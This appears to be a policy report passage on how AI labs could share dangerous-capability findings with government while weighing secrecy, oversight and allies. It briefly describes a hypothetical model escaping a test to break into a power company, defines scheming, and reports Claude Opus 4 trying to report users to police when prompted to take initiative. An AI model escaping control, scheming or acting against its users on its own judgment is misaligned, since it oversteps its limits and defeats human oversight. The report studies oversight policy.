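The history of a secret NSA design supports this objection. In 1993, the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen with a court order. Five outside cryptographers studied the chip's classified algorithm and found no significant risk. The following year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the government's access by forging a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. The fault was in the system around the algorithm the five had studied. Testers of an AI model could similarly score every answer correctly and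 still underestimate what the model can do, because attackers would prompt it more cleverly.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be better at finding technical errors than at challenging the NSA's choices.

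The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, even if the list of partners stayed secret.

CAISI, the civilian testing centre, might have provided a public second opinion. But in June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

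Congress has no set role either. Hickok notes that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. Democrats were still asking the White House for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would move the work into the open by creating a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. The regulator would run evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Congress would have a civilian body to question, but labs might volunteer less information to it, just as pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA.

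### Defenders and lab staff

Most people who defend American networks work for companies, hospitals and local governments. Hickok points out that many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not know how the government's benchmark works. They need to know when a new model makes an old defence unsafe, though they don't need the test questions. Trusted partners may find this out by using the model, but other defenders have to wait.

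Lab employees may disagree with what their company or an agency keeps secret. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, but it can't authorise them to disclose classified information. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets agency employees and contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it towards Congress. It would not cover lab staff who don't work on an intelligence contract.

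Even the official route can fail. In 2019, an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence kept it from the intelligence committees for about three weeks past the legal deadline, and released it only after the dispute had become public.

### Allies and China

Allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners. When Axios asked in August, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain can at least test many models through its own AI Security Institute, but smaller allies may have to rely on American judgements they can't examine. Hickok doubts many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

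The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States and nine other members launched in 2024, already provides a way to compare test methods. Sharing secret findings through it would be harder, because some members are outside the Five Eyes alliance and have no general agreement to share intelligence with the United States.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording, which is nearly identical. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statements on the AI channel don't define "incident" or specify who will operate it.

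The most obvious use of a secret channel would be to explain an accident. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion was not a military attack. The message would also reveal something about the model's abilities and which Chinese systems it had reached. Washington could send it in time only if the lab had already reported the escape.

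Having a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Overclassification

Agencies often keep more secret than they need to. The 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification because officials risked punishment for sharing secrets but not for withholding them. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read for the investigation should not have been classified. A senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. Both figures were impressions, and neither came from a random sample.

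Appeals provide better evidence, though also from an unusual sample. Since 1996, a panel of senior officials from several agencies has heard appeals from people after agencies refused their declassification requests. In its first two decades, the panel released all or part of roughly seven in ten documents it considered. People presumably appeal when they think an agency is wrong, so the rate for all secrets should be lower. The panel's decisions still show that officials with full access often disagree about what needs protection.

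Secrecy can also prevent publicity from disrupting an attack. The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest might have derailed the hijackings. A captured plotter, Ramzi Binalshibh, told interrogators that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, would have cancelled them if he had known about the arrest. Binalshibh was in CIA custody and under coercion, so his statement is weak evidence. But publicity could have worked this way even if no analyst had linked the arrest to the plot, because the plotters only needed to see the news.

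### How well do the usual checks work?

Legislative staff with security clearances matter because members of Congress rarely have the time or expertise to examine a technical programme alone. In 2003, the government briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the NSA's warrantless surveillance but barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to the vice president that he felt unable to evaluate the programme. A legislator given a model's benchmark scores under the same rules would have the same difficulty evaluating them.

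Staff with access can do much better. Staff working on the Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention reviewed more than six million pages and found that the agency had repeatedly misinformed Congress. But it took over five years for a summary to reach the public, and during that time CIA employees improperly searched the staff's computer files. To produce anything useful while a model is still in use, Congress would need AI specialists with security clearances already on its staff.

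*Inspectors general* work inside agencies, so they can compare what officials said with the underlying files. In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of FBI applications for surveillance of Americans and found apparent errors in all 25 that had supporting files. The department later judged very few of these errors important, but nobody outside could have found them. An inspector general could similarly check whether the NSA applied the threshold consistently to different labs. But the President can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

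*Delayed publication* suits secrets that lose their value over time. Most classified documents become public automatically only after 25 years, unless an exemption applies. By then, a record about an AI model would be mainly of historical interest. Software security researchers use much shorter delays. Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and reported in 2019 that they had met the deadline in about 96% of cases. A dangerous AI capability may not be fixable, so the publication date would have to depend on something else, such as when other labs' models could do the same thing.

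*Public summaries* let outsiders notice a problem without seeing the secrets behind it. American intelligence agencies publish how often the FBI searches certain foreign surveillance data for information on Americans. The number fell from almost three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Court criticism and changes to the FBI's search system caused much of the fall, but publication let people see whether the changes worked. The government could similarly publish how many models it has tested, how many crossed the threshold and how often it asked a lab to wait.

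Agencies tend to overestimate the harm such figures would do. For decades, the government mostly refused to publish the total intelligence budget, arguing that yearly changes could help adversaries. The 9/11 Commission recommended publishing it, and Congress required this from 2007. The government has published the total nearly every year since, with no publicly known damage.

*Sunset dates* force officials to justify a secret again or give it up, but only if the people deciding know what they are renewing. Congress extended the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public and many members did not know the programme existed. In 2011, the House intelligence committee did not share the administration's classified explanation with other members. After Snowden revealed the programme, an independent oversight board with access to the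 files found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. When the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

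## How could a channel for each kind of finding be laid out?

Since 2024, researchers have published several designs for getting a lab's findings to people who can act on them, but no government has built any of them in full. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that future AI risks will be harder to address ad hoc, which is a reason to settle a channel's details before anyone needs it.

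### Designs from 2024

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, modeled its proposed channel on software security, where someone who discovers a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes later. IAPS divided the work among *finders*, who discover that a model can do something dangerous, *defenders*, who can reduce the harm, and a government *coordinator*, who passes reports from finders to defenders. Each type of danger would have its own working group of agencies, so the coordinator could send a biological finding to every agency in the biological group at once. IAPS expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year and thought an office of 15 people could handle them for about $8 million.

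*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the coordinator. The bureau was already collecting some test results under an order from President Biden. But it also administers export controls, so after the Fable 5 order a lab might hesitate to send it bad news.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should see which information. Only the government would learn how a lab trains its models, including which biological data it uses. Results of dangerous-capability evaluations, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to outside experts and to labs that contribute reports of their own. To discourage labs from dropping out, each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for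 taking part in good faith. The paper leaves open when a lab should report.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, consider when a lab should report a dangerous capability. They break the capability into the simpler skills a model must have first, and arrange these skills in zones leading up to a line that no model should cross without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model can't reason about undermining its overseers until it can reason that somebody oversees it. The lab would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as its tests revealed one of these early skills. The closer the skill was to the line, the more tightly the institute would protect the report. It might classify the most sensitive reports and discuss them only with cleared lab staff, while sending tear-line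 versions to similar institutes abroad.

This scheme would give the earliest warning, but labs and governments would have to agree in advance on which skills come first. That seems feasible for scheming, where the skills build on one another logically. It is harder in biology, where a model might help an expert with a late step before it could help a beginner with an early one. A model that gained several skills in one training run could also skip the early zones.

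In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) relied less on companies to come forward. They wanted officials to interview lab employees regularly and place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. They also wanted officials to staff a hotline with people who would recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario of a model escaping control, some employees worry about national security but don't know whom to contact.

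Governments and labs have since adopted parts of these designs. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles the exchange between labs that Kolt and colleagues wanted, but it does not include the government or outside experts. California requires regular risk summaries and protects some employees who report dangers. The federal government now asks labs in its guidance to report near misses. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and no federal agency serves as coordinator for biological findings.

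Most laws also require reports only after an incident or on a fixed date, so an early sign of danger seldom triggers one. This matters because companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, as IAPS notes in presenting *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. That report proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use, meant to work under the rules in California, New York and the EU.

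### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. Sharing would stay voluntary, but officials would prepare a mandatory scheme in case labs stopped cooperating. Lawyers had reportedly already advised one frontier developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability and regulation.

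Labs that disclose findings can also look worse than labs that don't. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to outsiders such as the police. Several rivals' models later showed similar behaviour in tests.

*After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook by Rosen and Covino for IAPS, would split the coordinator's job between two agencies. CAISI would gather findings from labs and outside testers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine them with classified intelligence and issue warnings at suitable classification levels. The playbook also proposes that CAISI negotiate access to models that companies use only internally, since its existing agreements seem to cover only models intended for release. In a serious incident, a council could call on a reserve of outside experts with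 security clearances.

Hersman's fusion centre would bring company and government staff together in one organisation, with classified computers and a governing body that includes both. Labs would send it suspicious patterns of use, risky prompts and outputs, capability findings and evidence of foreign targeting. They would not share identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Regulators and police could not use the shared threat data to punish companies. She would start with biology, where she thinks the next crisis is likely.

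Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which has legal authority to handle information about Americans and can bring several intelligence agencies together. But the centre had access to the reports about Abdulmutallab in 2009 and did not connect them. A new fusion centre could fail in the same way unless specific people were responsible for investigating each finding until it was resolved.

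| Design | What labs report | To whom | When | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities, and ones useful for defence | Bureau of Industry and Security, then defenders | Before the news becomes public | Private while defenders prepare |
| Kolt and colleagues | Training details, risks, incidents and safeguards | Government; some also to labs and experts | Left open | Training details for government only |
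| Pistillo and Stix | Early skills that lead to a dangerous capability | AI safety institutes | When a lab's tests first reveal them | Tighter as the danger gets closer |
| Egan and colleagues | Capabilities and test results | CAISI | Voluntarily, with a mandatory scheme in reserve | Classified reports to Congress, with public versions |
| Rosen and Covino | Risks from released and internal models | CAISI, working with the intelligence office | No fixed deadline | Warnings at several classification levels |
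| Hersman | Misuse, capabilities and foreign targeting | A joint fusion centre | Day to day and in crises | Classified, with tear lines |

### Choices every design must make

A lab with an ambiguous finding may not know which agency deals with it, so a single office for all findings saves time. But that office would be an attractive target for spies, and its staff may know too little about any particular field. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies might be better recipients for cyber and biological findings. A government could combine the two approaches by having labs send a short alert to one office and letting specialists collect the details separately. IAPS intended its coordinator as a minimum, so a lab could still call someone it knew at the health department.

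The channel's *host* agency affects what labs are willing to reveal. Labs already send models to CAISI, and its staff can discuss unclassified results with researchers who have no clearance. An intelligence agency knows more about who might want a capability, but may also want to use it. Rosen and Covino propose splitting the work between the two kinds of agency, which leaves a civilian body in charge of contact with the labs. The split could also create an information-sharing gap like the one between the CIA and the FBI in 2001, unless a small *intelligence desk* has access to both sides' files and a duty to search them.

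A fixed threshold makes it harder for a lab to persuade itself that a result can wait. But it can miss an ability nobody expected, and experts interviewed by IAPS warned that many small improvements could add up to a danger. Labs could have a duty to report anything above the threshold, while any tester could use their judgment to report something below it. Officials would have to sort these reports. CISA already sorts software flaws by what officials should do about them, from monitoring them to acting immediately, and IAPS suggested a similar system for capabilities.

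Labs can *push* information to agencies, but they can only volunteer what seems important to them. An agency that knows about a weapons programme may need to *request* a test result that the lab thought was unimportant. The request could reveal a secret, because asking every lab about one rare task suggests that somebody is attempting it. The agency could hide the question in a list of ten, or ask it during the kind of routine interview that Wasil and colleagues propose.

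Agencies need deadlines as much as labs do. A lab can send a short alert within hours because the alert doesn't have to explain why the model behaved as it did. If the agency has no duty to reply, the lab can't tell whether silence means that analysts found nothing or that nobody looked. The agency could reply that it found a match, that it searched and found none, or that it has no answer yet. If harmless cases always get a quick answer, a slow one suggests that the agency has found something. The agency could reduce this problem by sending routine replies at the deadline.

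A log should record who opened each file, what they asked and when they got an answer. Someone other than the system's administrator should keep the log, because an administrator who copied files could otherwise erase the evidence. An inspector general could also use the log to find unanswered questions.

Different parts of a finding need to stay secret for different lengths of time. The main result might become public once the safeguards work or other labs' models can do the same thing, but prompts that still produce dangerous answers should stay secret.

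The table below applies these choices to four kinds of information. The times are suggestions that labs and agencies could test in drills.

| Information | First message | First recipient | What the sender holds back | Reply due | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Two-line alert within 4 hours of discovery | CAISI | Prompts and transcripts | 24 hours | Safeguards work, or other models catch up |
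| Incident | Notice within 24 hours | CAISI and the owner of any affected system | Details that would help other attackers | 24 hours | The lab has fixed the flaw |
| Suspicious customer | Description of the behaviour within 24 hours | Intelligence desk | Identity and conversations, unless the law allows disclosure | 48 hours | The investigation ends |
| Agency's warning to a lab | Tear-line report as soon as the source's owner agrees | The lab's named security contact | The source | 48 hours, with the number of matching accounts | A set date, unless the agency renews it |

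### A biological finding from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, the US government has adopted this layout, with CAISI as the front door and staff on loan from several agencies at the intelligence desk. Northfield, an invented American lab, is testing an unreleased model.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, a tester notices that the model unexpectedly helps a beginner with one step of a harmful biological task. Northfield's previous model couldn't do this. A colleague repeats the test and gets the same result by 11 a.m. The lab limits access to the model to four people and moves the transcripts out of its ordinary test database.

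At 1 p.m., Northfield's named contact sends CAISI a two-line alert:

> An unreleased model gives beginners substantial help with one step of a harmful biological task.
> We have restricted the model. Please tell us by 1 p.m. tomorrow whether anyone is seeking this help.

The alert leaves out the task and the step, so a leak wouldn't give anyone instructions. CAISI's duty officer records the alert, replies within 30 minutes with the name of the official responsible for the case, and tells the intelligence desk.

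Northfield puts the prompts, the transcripts and the name of the step in a *sealed annex*, kept on a separate computer at the lab. The computer records each time someone opens the file and blocks copying. Two cleared government biologists and an analyst from the intelligence desk arrive at 4 p.m. to read the annex. With the four people at Northfield, it has seven readers, the best number for this kind of detail under the earlier leak model.

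By 8 p.m., the biologists have confirmed that the model's help is real. The model makes one mistake that an expert would notice and a beginner probably wouldn't, so a beginner might still fail. The biologists still decide the finding needs action within a day, because the next version may not make the mistake.

The analyst returns to her office and searches the agencies' classified files for anyone attempting the step. Shortly after midnight, she finds a three-week-old report from an allied intelligence service. A small group abroad has been asking commercial AI models for help with this step and complaining that the answers are useless. The agency that received the report had given it low priority because of those complaints. Northfield's finding makes the report much more urgent, because the group might succeed with a newer model.

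The ally controls any further sharing of its report, so at 6 a.m. on Tuesday the analyst asks permission to warn Northfield. The ally agrees at 11 a.m., on condition that she leaves out the country and the source. At 12:30 p.m., half an hour before the deadline, Northfield receives a tear-line reply. It states with moderate confidence that a group has sought this help from commercial models since the spring, and describes two features of the group's accounts. It also asks Northfield to call the desk before suspending any accounts, so that the group doesn't learn it has been noticed.

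An engineer without a clearance can use this reply. She searches the accounts on Northfield's released models and finds 40 with both features, including three whose users have asked about related subjects. Northfield gives the desk these numbers but not the users' names or conversations. Its lawyers then work out with the government what else it can lawfully disclose.

Meanwhile, CAISI's biologists have written a short test that other labs can run without seeing the annex. At 3 p.m., CAISI sends the test in a warning to a named contact at each lab, including labs outside the Frontier Model Forum. Northfield agreed to this in advance, and the warning doesn't name it. The warning also contains none of the ally's intelligence, so CAISI doesn't need the ally's permission. Each lab must report its result by Thursday but decides for itself what to do about its models.

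On Wednesday night, another invented lab, Calder, reports that its newest model, which customers have been using for a month, gives the same help. Calder blocks the dangerous answers the next morning and begins its own search for the group's accounts. Northfield could not have found this problem, because it can't search Calder's accounts and had no particular reason to test Calder's model.

Northfield releases its own model ten weeks later. It publishes a summary explaining that testers found the model gave unexpected help with a biological task, that government experts confirmed the finding, and that new safeguards blocked the dangerous answers in later tests. CAISI includes the case in its yearly count of alerts. The annex stays sealed, with a review after a year. The ally decides how long its intelligence remains secret.

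Real cases would seldom go as well as this example, in which the right report happened to exist, the analyst recognised it, and the ally replied within five hours. Most searches would probably find no match. That result would still help a lab decide how urgently to act, but it wouldn't prove that nobody was seeking the help, because the agencies may not know about every group.

### The same finding with one link missing

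Without the intelligence desk, Monday would go the same way until 8 p.m., when the biologists confirm the finding. Northfield would then promise to strengthen its safeguards before release, and CAISI would close the case. Nobody would be responsible for asking the intelligence agencies about who might want the help.

The agency keeps the ally's report at low priority because, as far as it knows, no model can help with the step. Northfield hears nothing about a threat, so it assumes nobody is trying. Both judgements are reasonable given what each side knows, but either side would change its mind if it saw the other's evidence.

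CAISI sees no emergency, so it plans to take up the warning to other labs at a meeting the following month. Before that meeting, the group opens an account with Calder and gets the help it wanted. CAISI's file describes a success in which a lab reported a danger promptly, experts confirmed it and the lab agreed to fix it.

A duty to reply could have exposed this gap by 1 p.m. on Tuesday, because the log would have shown that nobody had answered Northfield's question about whether anyone was seeking the help. The duty would also have to require a search of the agencies' files. Otherwise, an official could have met the deadline by writing "no known threat" without checking, which would have reassured Northfield without making it any safer.

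### The same finding with bulk access

Suppose instead that officials, worried about blind spots, copy every annex and the analysts' notes to a shared classified network, where 500 cleared people can open them. This speeds up the search. An analyst who remembers the ally's report opens Northfield's annex on Monday evening and makes the connection several hours earlier than the intelligence desk did.

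But a leak is much more likely. In the earlier model, the probability rises from about 0.35% with seven readers to 22% with 500, not counting the network's administrators.

On Tuesday night, one administrator copies the whole collection and posts it online. He wants to expose the government's secret dealings with AI companies and has no interest in biology. The group finds Northfield's prompts in the files and tries them on Calder's model, which still has no safeguard against them. The group also reads the analyst's notes, realises that someone has reported its complaints about AI models and starts looking for the informant.

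The collection includes annexes that other labs sent in earlier cases. Those labs respond by sending only two-line alerts, which have too little detail for analysts to match with intelligence. The government may therefore miss the next group as well.

Officials could keep some of the benefit of wide access by letting the 500 people search the alerts and request a case's annex from the official in charge of it. But Northfield deliberately left the name of the step out of its alert, so an analyst searching for it wouldn't find the case. Someone would still have to read both the annex and the ally's report.
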